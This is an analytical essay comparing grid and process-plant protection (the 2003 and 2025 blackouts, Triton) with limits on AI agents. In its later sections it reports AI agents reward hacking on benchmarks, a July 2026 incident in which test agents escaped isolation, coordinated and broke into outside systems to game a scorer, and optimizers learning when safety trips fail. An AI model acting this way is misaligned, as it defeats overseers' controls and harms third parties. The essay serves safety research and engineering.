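Two equal lines can safely use half of their combined capacity, and ten can use 90 per cent. If the lines differ in capacity, the loss of the largest usually sets the limit, so a 1,000-megawatt line and a 600-megawatt line can together safely carry only 600 megawatts.

The rule applies again after each loss. If three 1,000-megawatt lines carry 2,000 megawatts and one fails, the other two are at their ratings. Losing a second would put all 2,000 megawatts on the last line, so operators have to cut the flow to 1,000 megawatts before anything else fails.

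### Relay trips in the August 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces it to Ohio, where several high-voltage lines around Cleveland and Akron touched untrimmed trees and tripped, starting at 15:05. Those trips were correct, because each line had a real short circuit. But at 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line tripped without a short circuit, and this set off the cascade.

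An impedance relay tripped it. This kind of relay divides the voltage on a line by the current, and the result drops in a short circuit because the voltage falls and the current rises. The relay checks three zones. It trips the line immediately for a fault in Zone 1, which covers the nearest 80 per cent of the line. It waits briefly for a fault in Zone 2, which reaches slightly past the far end. It waits one or two seconds for a fault in Zone 3, which reaches much further and is a backup in case equipment nearer the fault does not work. The delays let the nearest relay act alone, so that the grid loses as little as possible.

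The Sammis-Star line was carrying more than its emergency rating at a low voltage. In an invented example, a voltage at 80 per cent of normal and a current at 160 per cent would make the relay measure half the normal impedance, which a distant short circuit could also produce. The zone 3 relay tripped the line, as its settings required.

Power then shifted to other lines and overloaded them. Two more trips, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, cut the main routes into northern Ohio from the south and west. At 16:10:38.6 the last 345-kilovolt line linking northern Ohio to the east tripped. Power for Cleveland and Detroit now had to come the other way round Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700. Seven seconds later the whole north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had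 shut down.

Thirteen other important lines had tripped in the same way as Sammis-Star before 16:10:39. An overloaded line heats up slowly, and one in Ohio had carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. The Task Force estimated that without the fast trips the grid might have held for 15 minutes to an hour, long enough for someone to recognise the problem and disconnect some customers.

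That estimate is uncertain. The Task Force conceded that no model could predict how long each line would have lasted, and people in Ohio had already had an hour to act since the first line failed. An automatic response would have been more likely to work. According to the Task Force, disconnecting customers using 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before Sammis-Star tripped might have prevented the blackout. That is about 2.4 per cent of the demand in the area that eventually lost power.

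Line trips also helped contain the blackout, so slowing relays everywhere would not have been the answer either. Two long lines between Pennsylvania and New York tripped early in the surge, and the grid to the south and west of the split was mostly unaffected. The Task Force advised against automatic schemes to cut a region off before a surge arrived, because the separation could itself cause damaging swings and nothing that day would have triggered it in time. One automatic scheme, meant to respond to the loss of a line between New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces, mistakenly reacted to the surge and disconnected 380 megawatts of generation while the line was still working.

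### Load shedding

Load shedding means deliberately cutting off some customers so that the others keep their power. Under-frequency load shedding does this automatically. In 2003 it generally started at 59.3 hertz and disconnected more customers as the frequency fell, up to at least 25 to 30 per cent of demand. The last step came just above 57.5 hertz, where the generators' own protection disconnects them to avoid damage, because load shedding was meant to happen before any power stations disconnected.

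Suppose part of the grid becomes isolated, with 10,000 megawatts of demand and 8,500 of generation. Shedding 1,500 megawatts of demand would restore the balance. But if the owner of a 1,000-megawatt power station has set it to trip at 59.5 hertz, it disconnects before the shedding starts, and the shortfall grows to 2,500 megawatts. The setting protects the turbine from a frequency that would not have damaged it, and makes every other station in the area more likely to trip.

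The Task Force found that many generators' settings in 2003 were not coordinated with load shedding in their region. Some generators tripped when the voltage fell to 90 per cent of normal, although the Task Force saw no need for a threshold above 80 per cent. New York shed 10,648 megawatts of load and Ontario shed 7,800, but most of both still lost power. New England's supply and demand were nearly balanced when it separated, and most of it kept power after shedding 1,098 megawatts. The generator settings do not explain all of the power losses, because the swings on the grid were so large that even well-coordinated shedding might have failed.

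Load shedding can also overshoot. Western New York ended up connected to 2,300 megawatts of Ontario's hydroelectric power while it was disconnecting its own customers. The frequency there rose to 63.4 hertz, which tripped five nuclear units.

Coordination is necessary because a setting that makes sense for one company's turbine can harm the regional grid, and the company has little reason to consider that harm. The Task Force's first recommendation was therefore to make compliance with reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. NERC's standards now cover how much load a relay must tolerate and how it should behave during power swings that will settle by themselves.

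### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

*Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal* (Pacheco, 2025) reports that the blackout, which left 60 million people without power, began with voltage that was too high. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in Europe. The 49-member panel that investigated the blackout included staff of the Spanish and Portuguese grid operators, but was led by people from two unaffected operators. The panel did not assign liability.

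Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage, and supplying it raises the voltage. A long line carrying little power supplies it. Many of Spain's generators were absorbing reactive power that day, so each one that disconnected raised the voltage for the rest.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
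| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts of solar disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts of wind and solar disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | Spain's alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three listed losses total 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds. The panel found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Spain's higher voltage limit also left little margin below the voltage at which generators disconnected.

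Other safeguards contributed to the rise in voltage. About half an hour earlier, the Spanish and French operators had used an agreed procedure to damp power oscillations across the network. The procedure worked, but it reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage, though not beyond its limits. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations. The reactors had to be reconnected manually, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use.

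Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. It compensates for too little generation, but disconnecting customers also reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

Dalrymple's essay on preventing blackouts, published about five weeks after this one, suggests turning requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations that an AI controller must provably satisfy. A proof about minimum voltage would not have helped in this blackout. Adding a maximum voltage for each generator might not help either, because a generator can meet it by disconnecting. The specification would have to cover voltage across the whole network after the protective actions, and would need a model of how everyone's equipment is set.

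### Many copies of one model

The N−1 rule works only if planners know which elements can fail together. If a company runs 500 copies of one AI model, the copies are, for this purpose, closer to a single element than to 500 separate ones.

Suppose a monitor wrongly halts each of the 500 copies on 1 day in 1,000. If the halts are independent, an average of 0.5 copies are halted per day, and ten copies are almost never halted on the same day. If the halts instead come from bad updates to the monitor, each of which halts every copy at once, the average is the same, but all 500 copies stop together about once every three years. The company could not distinguish these two cases from the failure rate of a single copy.

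Using two providers helps only if each can carry the whole load. Suppose a hospital group's appointment system sends 1,200 requests a minute, split equally between two AI providers that each accept up to 1,000. If one provider suspends its model, the other receives all 1,200 and rejects 200. The hospital group's software tries each rejected request three more times, so the provider now receives 1,800 requests a minute from a customer that normally sends 600. Its monitor classifies the surge as an attack and blocks the account. Like the relay on the Sammis-Star line, the monitor has worked as designed, but it has cut the hospital group off from its only remaining provider.

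The provider may not see some of the harm that halting an agent causes. Suppose that an agent orders insulin for a chain of pharmacies, which now keep only two days' stock because deliveries are regular. If the provider halts the agent on a Friday evening and nobody notices, some pharmacies will run out by Monday, but the provider's records would show a successful halt. The pharmacies should therefore treat losing the agent as a separate hazard, with its own alarm and a substitute such as a standing order.

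The comparison with grids fails when the model itself is faulty. A short circuit on one power line is no evidence that other lines are faulty, but every copy of a model has the same flaws, so the provider may be right to stop them all. A customer that wants to keep operating during such a shutdown needs a different kind of backup, such as another company's model, ordinary software or trained staff.

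The same difference affects load shedding. If a provider is short of computing capacity, it makes sense to suspend holiday planning before hospital work. But if an attacker has found a way to control the model, that order leaves the compromised model running only where it can do the most harm. Each kind of emergency therefore needs its own shedding order, as the Iberian load shedding showed.

### Coordinating settings between providers and customers

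AI providers and their customers could apply the principle used for grid relays, that the protection nearest the fault acts first. The customer would pause the one agent that misbehaves. If that failed, the provider would suspend the customer's account, and would suspend the model for everyone only as a last resort.

To set the delays, each side needs figures from the other. In the earlier example, an agent deletes 20 files a second, the customer's file backup can restore 1,000, and a halt takes 15 seconds to work. After 50 seconds the agent will have deleted as many files as the backup can restore, so a provider acting as backup protection can wait at most 35 seconds before starting a halt. Only the customer knows how much its file backup can restore. If the provider set a one-minute delay for all its customers, it would act too late for this one, and if it set no delay, it would halt accounts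 over faults that customers could have handled themselves.

Grid companies can share their trip settings fairly freely, but an AI provider that published its monitor's exact threshold would help attackers stay below it. The provider could instead publish what it will suspend, how much notice it will give, what error message the customer's software will receive, and who can lift the suspension. This would be enough for a customer to plan a substitute and to stop its software from retrying.

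Exempting important customers from a protective action can block the action when it is needed. Dalrymple gives the example of engineers who stop an AI system from shutting down power plants when demand is high, and so also prevent a necessary emergency shutdown. A rule that nobody may suspend a hospital's account would have the same defect, since it would also protect an intruder who had taken over the account.

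Customers would also have to practise working without the model. The equivalent for grids is a black-start test, which checks that a power station can restart without outside power. According to Digital Substation, a trade publication, the Iberian recommendations call for these tests every three years and after significant changes to protection systems. In 2003 at least 17 generating units tripped because their own equipment had lost power, which in some cases came from the grid. A customer could have the same problem if the help desk that is supposed to restore its service runs on the suspended model.

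This coordination is unlikely to happen by itself, for the same reason as with the generators. A provider is blamed if it fails to stop a dangerous agent, but most of the harm from an unnecessary halt falls on its customers, so it will tend to set its trips too tightly. A regulator could require providers to report halts and their consequences, which would at least show how often halts cause harm. The requirement would need to be specific, because after the 2003 blackout the owners of 40 per cent of the generators that shut down gave investigators no useful information about why.

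## Testing the limit against a system that searches for ways around it

The reactor's pressure trip met its target on the assumption that the cooling fails no more often when the trip is broken than when it works. This assumption is reasonable for a pump, which wears out at the same rate either way. It may be false for a controller that can detect whether the trip is working, or for an intruder.

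### Random and chosen failures

The trip has 4.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, and a yearly test keeps its average probability of failure on demand at 0.018. The cooling fails 0.1 times a year. A cooling failure therefore coincides with a broken trip

0.1 × 0.018 = 0.0018 times a year

or about once in 560 years.

Now suppose that a system controlling the reactor can see when the trip has failed, and raises the pressure only then. It doesn't have to wait for the cooling to fail as well. It needs only the trip to fail at some point in the year, and the probability of that is

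1 − e^(−0.0000041 × 8,760) = 0.035

or 3.5 per cent, about 20 times as high, although the trip is exactly the same.

The factor of 20 is roughly 2 divided by the average number of random demands between tests, here 0.1. The rarer the random demands, the more the risk multiplies when a system starts to choose them. Testing more often, the usual remedy, does not help much.

| Arrangement | Random demands meeting a broken trip, per year | Chance per year for a system that waits for a failure |
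|---|---|---|
| Yearly test | 0.0018 | 3.5% |
| Monthly test | 0.00015 | 3.5% |
| Yearly test, and a self-check that reveals half the hidden failures at once | 0.0009 | 1.8% |

A monthly test does not change the last column, because a system that acts within minutes of the failure finishes long before the next test. To reduce that figure, the engineer has to make hidden failures rarer, for instance by having the equipment report when it fails.

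These figures leave out the operator, who fails to deal with the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve, which fails 1 time in 100. Counting both, the vessel bursts with a frequency of

0.035 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000035 a year

which is about 18 times the company's target of 2 in a million. Even this is too optimistic, because it lets the system choose its moment for the trip but not for the other layers. A system that controls the plant could first set off a dozen minor alarms, so that the operator misses the important one. And if the relief valve's failures are also hidden until a yearly test on the same day, the valve has about a 2 per cent chance of failing during the year. The trip and the valve would then both fail before the next test with a probability of about 0.0007. A system that waited for both would burst the vessel about once in 1,400 years, compared with once in 560,000 years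 for random cooling failures.

A protection layer's failure probability is an average over the times when demands happen to arrive, so an engineer can multiply the probabilities of several layers only if nothing is choosing those times.

### An optimizer that learns when the trip is broken

A system can behave this way without bad intentions or any information about whether the trip works. Suppose an optimizer adjusts the reactor to finish each batch as fast as possible, and batches finish sooner at higher temperatures, which also raise the pressure. The optimizer raises the pressure a little at a time. If the trip works, it stops the first batch to reach 8 bar and ruins it, so the optimizer learns to stay lower. If the trip has failed, the batch continues, and the optimizer records a good result and tries 8.2 bar. Dangerous pressures then occur mainly when the trip is broken, because only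 the trip discouraged them.

The same optimizer might also schedule maintenance. Each test of the trip interrupts production, so a schedule that postpones tests scores better, and the trip's probability of failure rises without anyone having decided that it should. Koelemij, a process automation consultant, warns in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) of changes that look plausible one by one but together bring a plant closer to danger, such as delayed maintenance, altered alarm priorities and setpoints that move gradually. The change reviews described earlier would consider each change separately and might approve them all.

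### Triton

Process plants have already had to deal with deliberate attacks on their safety systems. In 2017, intruders installed malware on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex range, ran the logic for the plant's emergency trips. Someone who could rewrite that logic could disable the trips while the plant kept running normally, then create a dangerous condition at a time they chose.

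The malware, now known as Triton, was discovered because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down. FireEye, the security company that investigated, thought the intruders were probably developing a way to cause physical damage and had triggered the shutdown by accident. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block changes to their programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them, which left a bypass open, as the lever at Buncefield had.

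This kind of intruder is worse than the system in the calculation, which had to wait for the trip to fail. The figure of 4.1 failures per million hours measures how often parts break, so it would have been the same however easy the controllers were to reprogram. A more reliable valve would not have made the plant any safer from this attack.

According to Derbyshire, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, published before the attack, already required a security risk assessment of the protective system as part of the first hazard assessment, and pointed to three guidance documents. He found it odd that the standard required companies to identify threats but not to do the engineering and continuing management that would deal with them. Triton supports his complaint. An assessment at the design stage could have recorded that the key must stay in the locked position, but only regular checks would have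 found it in the wrong position years later.

Koelemij argues that traditional process safety mainly addresses accidental failures. He also asks whether someone could deliberately induce an AI with authority over a plant to make unsafe decisions while it appeared to work correctly. Such an attacker would not need to tamper with the safety controller.

### Goodhart's law

A limit can also fail while all its equipment works, if it applies to a quantity that usually, but not always, accompanies the harm. Goodhart's law, which goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart in 1975, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is why Dalrymple and colleagues distrust measurable proxies for harm. They conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate to stay reliable, particularly for a system that is good at planning.

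A developer who wants to keep an agent from losing a company's data might cap the number of files it may delete in a day. This works well against ordinary data loss, because people usually lose data by deleting files. But an agent told to free up disk space could replace each file with an empty one of the same name, which would erase all the data without counting as a deletion.

The more plans a system searches, the more likely it is to find such a gap. Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 frees the space in a way that the cap does not count. A worker who follows the first plan they think of will almost never find one. A system that examines 10,000 plans has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a system that examines 50,000 has a chance of over 99 per cent. If it then picks the plan that frees the most space, it will tend to pick one of these, because only these plans can free more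 than the cap allows.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimise it eventually stops. A system gains nothing by keeping a reactor far below its temperature limit, whereas a support agent told to minimise complaints could always gain a little more by making the complaint form harder to find. Such a specification removes the pressure to keep optimising the limit itself, but not the pressure from the task, which made the empty files attractive.

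Dividing the work among several agents can create a similar gap. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company in which five service roles, such as billing and retention, can each compensate a customer up to a local limit, and a shared cap applies to the total. With invented figures of £50 per role and a £150 cap, all five roles could stay within their own limits and still pay out £250. The customer gets help and each payment looks correct, so the breach shows only in the combined ledger.

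### Agents that game a score

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested how readily seven agents exploit such gaps. They gave the agents small data-prediction tasks with a score to improve, and planted a shortcut in each task. In one task, the records came from a set of sources, such as users or devices, that appeared in both the training data and the public test. An agent could learn the real relationship between the measurements and the answer, or it could look up the average of each source's known answers. The lookup raised the public score but failed on a hidden test, where all the sources were new.

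Two AI judges classified the submitted solutions as reward hacking, which raises the score without achieving its purpose, in 57.1 per cent of their decisions. The rate was 82.5 per cent on the task with shared sources and 16.3 per cent on a task where the data contained nothing to learn. The judges agreed with each other 93.6 per cent of the time, and the team also checked their decisions against human annotations.

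In half of the runs behind the headline figure, the instructions did not mention this kind of shortcut, and a person told only to get the lowest error might use it in good faith. The other half are a better test because the prompt warned against leakage, duplicated data and shared sources. With the warning, the rate fell from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcut slightly more often. For most of the agents, the warning did not work as a limit.

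Agents do not game every score this often. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested different models on tasks with tools and found rates from 0 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These rates seem to depend heavily on how tempting and how clearly forbidden the shortcut is. An engineer who needed a demand rate for an AI agent, like the reactor's 0.1 a year, would have trouble justifying any particular number.

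### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the controls that isolated them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident is not direct evidence about its public products. The company said a primary cause was the agents' attempts to cheat on the tasks.

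OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked. The investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the evidence. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators stated that they had disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions.

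On this account, the agents were trying to get a passing score, as in the benchmark, and Hugging Face's security stood in the way. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so much of the intrusion could not have improved their results.

Difficult tasks raise the demand on a limit. In the incident, 198 of the 898 test tasks were ones that OpenAI's models had never solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. METR describes some of the tasks as impossible. An agent that rarely gives up will keep trying the remaining routes, including forbidden ones, so developers can lower the demand by giving it an acceptable way to report that it has failed.

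The other is that agents that share discoveries do not fail independently. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular hole in its isolation. If they work separately, one or two of them will probably get out. If they can share what they find, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one finds the hole and all of them can get out. As with the 500 copies of one model described earlier, tests on single agents would not reveal the difference.

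### Verifying the enforcing layer for every output

One reply is to assume that an agent might misbehave at any time, rather than estimate how often it will. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) takes this approach for an agent framework, the ordinary software that carries out what a language model decides. Moon and Varshney compare their approach with a relief valve, which opens at its set pressure whatever caused the pressure to rise.

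The proof uses Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs about code. It represents the AI as a procedure with no code inside, which may return any action of the permitted type at any step. The argument has three parts.

1. They define a simplified model of the framework together with a policy, and prove that every step of the model obeys the policy whatever action arrives.
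2. They prove that each step of a more detailed model of the framework matches a step of the simplified one, with the same action and a corresponding effect.
3. Any sequence of actions in the detailed model therefore has a matching sequence in the simplified one. Since that sequence obeys the policy, so does the original.

The method was applied to PocketFlow, a minimal framework, with an interface that allows four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace and use only tools on an approved list, and it sets a maximum number of steps. The proof covers every possible sequence of actions, so the agent gains nothing by choosing the worst moment to act. As with run-time assurance, switching to a different or more capable model does not require a new proof.

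The guarantee depends on "effect exclusivity", which means that the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. The theorem does not cover a bug in the operating system or a forgotten network connection. In July the agents exploited weaknesses in infrastructure around their test environment, which a proof about the framework alone would not have covered.

The policy may also leave something out. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and automatic checks rejected specifications that were too weak. In one test, the model writing the specification could see the framework's code, and the policy template did not fit the program. The model left a field empty, which made the safety rule about that field trivially true. The specification passed every check but enforced nothing for that field, like a pressure trip set at 80 bar instead of 8.

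The proof also doesn't cover the content of a permitted action. An agent allowed to send email, for example, can send a dishonest one. Moon and Varshney list truthfulness and manipulation among the properties outside the proof's scope. They warn that if the interface includes a general command line, the guarantee is no stronger than the limits on that command line. The method suits agents with a short list of actions, and they have not yet tried it on frameworks with dozens.

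The method can, however, cover some limits on cumulative totals, such as a maximum number of steps, because a policy may refer to the system's state as well as to the latest action. It could also cover a shared compensation cap if all five service roles paid through the same verified layer and that layer's policy included the cap.

### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

Koelemij would let an AI advise and optimise, but not change trip settings, modify shutdown logic, suppress safety functions or bypass independent safeguards. This would rule out the simplest failures, including an optimiser that raises its own limit. The Triton attack showed that somebody has to maintain this separation, because anyone on the network can reach a protective system that is connected to it and has an unlocked program.

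An agent without access to the trip can still learn whether it works, as the reactor's optimizer did by letting the pressure rise and seeing what happened. Hiding the trip's fault messages from the controller would therefore only partly solve the problem. The engineer could add a second, independent recorder that stops the plant if the pressure exceeds 8 bar without a trip. This would end the optimizer's experiments after the first one, but the recorder can fail too.

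The agent may also be able to get around the limit through people. If it writes the maintenance schedule or ranks the alarms, it influences when staff test the trip and what they notice, without touching the trip itself. Preventing this means removing those permissions as well, which gives up some of the savings that made the agent attractive.

### Adversarial testing

Developers can also have people or other AI systems attack the limit before anyone else does. This is the only one of the three replies that can reveal the need for a rule nobody thought of, such as one against emptying a file without deleting it. A proof covers only the properties in the specification, but a tester told to destroy the data by any means may find one that was left out.

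A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one, which gives the developer something to fix. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a driverless car that covers a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles if conditions stay the same, but that other drivers might become more aggressive around such cars once they got used to them. Inferring safety from failed attacks is harder still, because the next attacker may be more competent than the testers. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users found ways around its precautions within a day.

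A tester can still report how much effort an attack took. If a skilled team needed 200 hours to get past a limit, the limit would probably stop a casual attempt by an employee but not an agent that can run a thousand copies of itself overnight. The estimate becomes unreliable when the next model is better at searching than the team was, so developers would have to repeat the test with each new model, preferably with that model among the attackers.

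## Limits built for AI systems so far, and how they performed

Researchers have tried to limit four things: the commands an AI system sends to machines, the consequences of its actions, the numbers inside the model, and its calls to software tools. Most of this work is recent, and most of the tests are small.

### Commands to machines

The approach closest to engineering practice puts a safety filter between a language model and a physical machine. In their September 2026 survey, Du and Chan sort such systems by what the language model does, and find that the guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to moment-to-moment control.

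- In design-time systems, the model writes something that engineers verify before the machine runs. LLM4PLC, for example, generates code for industrial controllers. The usual guarantees apply in full, because the model has no part in the running plant.
- In supervisory systems, the model sets plans or targets while a separate controller moves the machine. SayCan, a robot planner, passes on only the steps that a learned estimate rates as feasible for the robot.
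- In systems that the model dominates, it issues the machine's actions itself. RT-2, which controls robots this way, has essentially no formal guarantee. Such systems need an outside monitor, such as the "safety chip", which translates a user's rules into formal logic and vetoes any action that would break them.

SayCan's check tests only whether an action is feasible, so it would let a robot put a metal bowl in a microwave oven if the robot were able to. Drone displays are better suited to filtering. In SwarmGPT, a language model writes the waypoints for a group of drones and an optimizer corrects them. The distance between two drones is a good variable to limit because sensors can measure it quickly and it is clearly linked to collisions.

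Du and Chan also cite a demonstration that attackers can jailbreak language models that control robots and make the robots act unsafely. A filter on distance or force should still work after a jailbreak, because it does not depend on the model's reasons. But it would not help with harms that depend on other variables. For example, a robot could hand a full kettle to a toddler while staying within every limit on speed and force.

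Measurements of performance are harder to find. Du and Chan say the evidence for planners like SayCan consists of simulations and robot demonstrations, and they want closed-loop benchmarks to replace the present evaluations. Until such benchmarks exist, it will be difficult to estimate a failure rate for one of these filters that can be compared with the reactor trip's 1 in 50.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's electricity grid. Together, these devices could replace the flexibility of several large power plants. Central control of so many devices is infeasible, so the project uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers learn by trial and error to act together. According to the project's description, grid operators are not adopting such methods because the methods lack safety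 guarantees.

The project aims to build a graded set of test problems, then build a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and then extend that platform to the gatekeeper that ARIA's programme originally planned. PSAL Oxford lists two outputs from 2026. One is a method for coordinating large numbers of devices that accounts for network constraints and uncertainty. The other shows that AI data centres could help steady the grid's frequency by capping the power their chips draw. Both are useful for running a grid, but the project's summary gives no safety guarantee or failure rate for either, so they are not yet evidence about gatekeepers.

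### Consequences of actions

Most safeguards on language models check the text of a request or an answer and refuse if it looks dangerous. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Refusal to Recovery* that a safeguard should instead predict what an action will lead to, and replace the action with a better one if the prediction is bad. Their guardrail, ReGuard, pairs a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to failure with a recovery policy that supplies a replacement, and they train the two together.

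The method adapts reachability analysis, the backward calculation of the safe set. The designer first defines a margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a state is then

V = the largest, over all policies, of the smallest margin along the way

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The monitor estimates the same quantity for each proposed action. If the estimate is positive, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the recovery policy's action replaces it.

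The formula for stopping distance gives V for a car approaching a wall. Nobody has such a formula for an agent that reads and writes text, so the team trained a small language model to estimate V by trial and error in a simulator, where the real margin was known. The results here come from the version Pandya and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference.

One test of ReGuard shows why the prediction matters. A shopping agent had to get a cart under a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. The cart held seven items worth $469.89. An unprotected agent, running on the Llama-3.1-8B model, first removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. That left four items, at $209.99, $101.99, $34.00 and $16.99. Removing the two most expensive would still have left a total of $50.99, so the agent could no longer meet the budget, although checkout was two steps away. Its final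 cart cost $118.98, compared with $40.94 with ReGuard.

ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, and the unprotected Llama models with four or five. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training. Eight carts are too few to rank these systems with any confidence. The task also has a simple solution, because removing the most expensive item each time always leaves the lowest possible total. Ordinary software could follow that rule, and a learned guardrail is more useful where nobody can write one.

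The driving test is more informative. A simulated car moved at constant speed among obstacles. A language model read a description of the scene and chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. In this test each guardrail's recovery policy drove the car throughout.

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training method, with the car's true position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text alone | 77.3% | 18.8% |
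| Recovery policy that learned from an AI judge's scores | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within eight points of a version given the car's exact position. GPT-5 might well have done better with more reasoning time, so the table doesn't show that general models are bad at this task.

ReGuard's monitor performed less well than its driving. It correctly passed 99 per cent of the actions from which the recovery policy could save the car, but caught only 56 per cent of those from which the policy could not, because it overestimated how well the policy would recover. The F-16's recovery system avoids this problem by always flying the same tested manoeuvre, whereas ReGuard has to predict the behaviour of a policy that it has also learned.

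### Recovering and refusing

Pandya and colleagues also compared ReGuard with a guardrail that flags danger and stops. They trained their own equivalent of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Each guardrail supervised three language models of different sizes.

LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm. It reached the goal no more often than the unprotected models did. A real car at speed can't be frozen in place, so the low failure rate means little. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, without retraining for each one.

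Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard did not substantially help, even when the policy drove well by itself. LlamaGuard had learned to recognise the last action before a crash, and by then it was often too late to recover. It was checking whether the car was in the constraint set (states where it has not yet crashed) when it needed to check the safe set (states where a crash can still be avoided). A developer who adds recovery to an existing classifier therefore also needs to make the classifier account for how much room the recovery needs.

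In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, which was another language model. One version of the driver followed advice only if it seemed urgent. ReGuard raised that driver's success rate from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. Some of its advice stressed the danger and put the word "right" in capitals. Pandya and colleagues had given ReGuard the correct direction to steer, so the test measured only how well it got the driver to follow its advice.

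This is encouraging for road safety but slightly worrying in other ways. The margin measures the distance to obstacles, so training rewards any wording that keeps the car away from them, including exaggeration. A guardrail that acts through people also needs a limit on how it persuades them, but as discussed earlier, there is no agreed variable for measuring manipulation.

Mathematically, the exact solution to the formula for V gives the largest possible safe set, but there is no such guarantee for a neural network that approximates V. The method also depends on a simulator that reports harm reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge in many areas where agents work. Each guardrail serves one fixed specification.

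### Hidden states

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and uses them to choose the next token. A limit on these numbers does not require a simulator of the outside world.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply control barrier functions to hidden states. Their method, BarrierSteer, works in three steps.

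1. They collect harmful and harmless responses and record the model's hidden state at every token.
2. They train small neural networks to score the states, positive for safe and negative for unsafe. Each network serves as a barrier function.
3. While the model is writing, the method checks the barrier condition at each token. If the condition fails, it makes the smallest change to the hidden state that satisfies it.

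A formula gives the change directly, so each correction takes about 2.4 milliseconds on the smallest model. The closest earlier method, SaP, needed at least 140 milliseconds. Combining 14 barriers, each for a different kind of harm, reduced the rate of harmful answers from 22.8 to 0.9 per cent.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on four models, without and with BarrierSteer. The ordinary attacks used the same nine methods as the barriers' training data, but targeted harmful behaviours that were not in that data. The adaptive attack used a new method, which searched for prompts that worked against the defended model.

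| Model | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 |

A process engineer would express these figures as risk reduction factors. On Ministral, BarrierSteer cut successful ordinary attacks by a factor of about 60, which would put it in the SIL 1 band. Against the adaptive attack, the factor was less than 4, which is below that band. On Gemma, BarrierSteer stopped all the ordinary attacks, but its factor against the adaptive attack was 1.3, and the result varied by 23 points between runs.

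Llama2 is the exception, where BarrierSteer cut the adaptive attack's success rate by a factor of 45. But a much simpler defence, which adds safety reminders to the user's prompt, did almost as well, cutting the rate from 72 to 2 per cent. With the reminders, though, Llama2 refused 68 per cent of harmless prompts, and its score on school maths problems fell from 21 to 10 per cent. BarrierSteer left both measures nearly unchanged.

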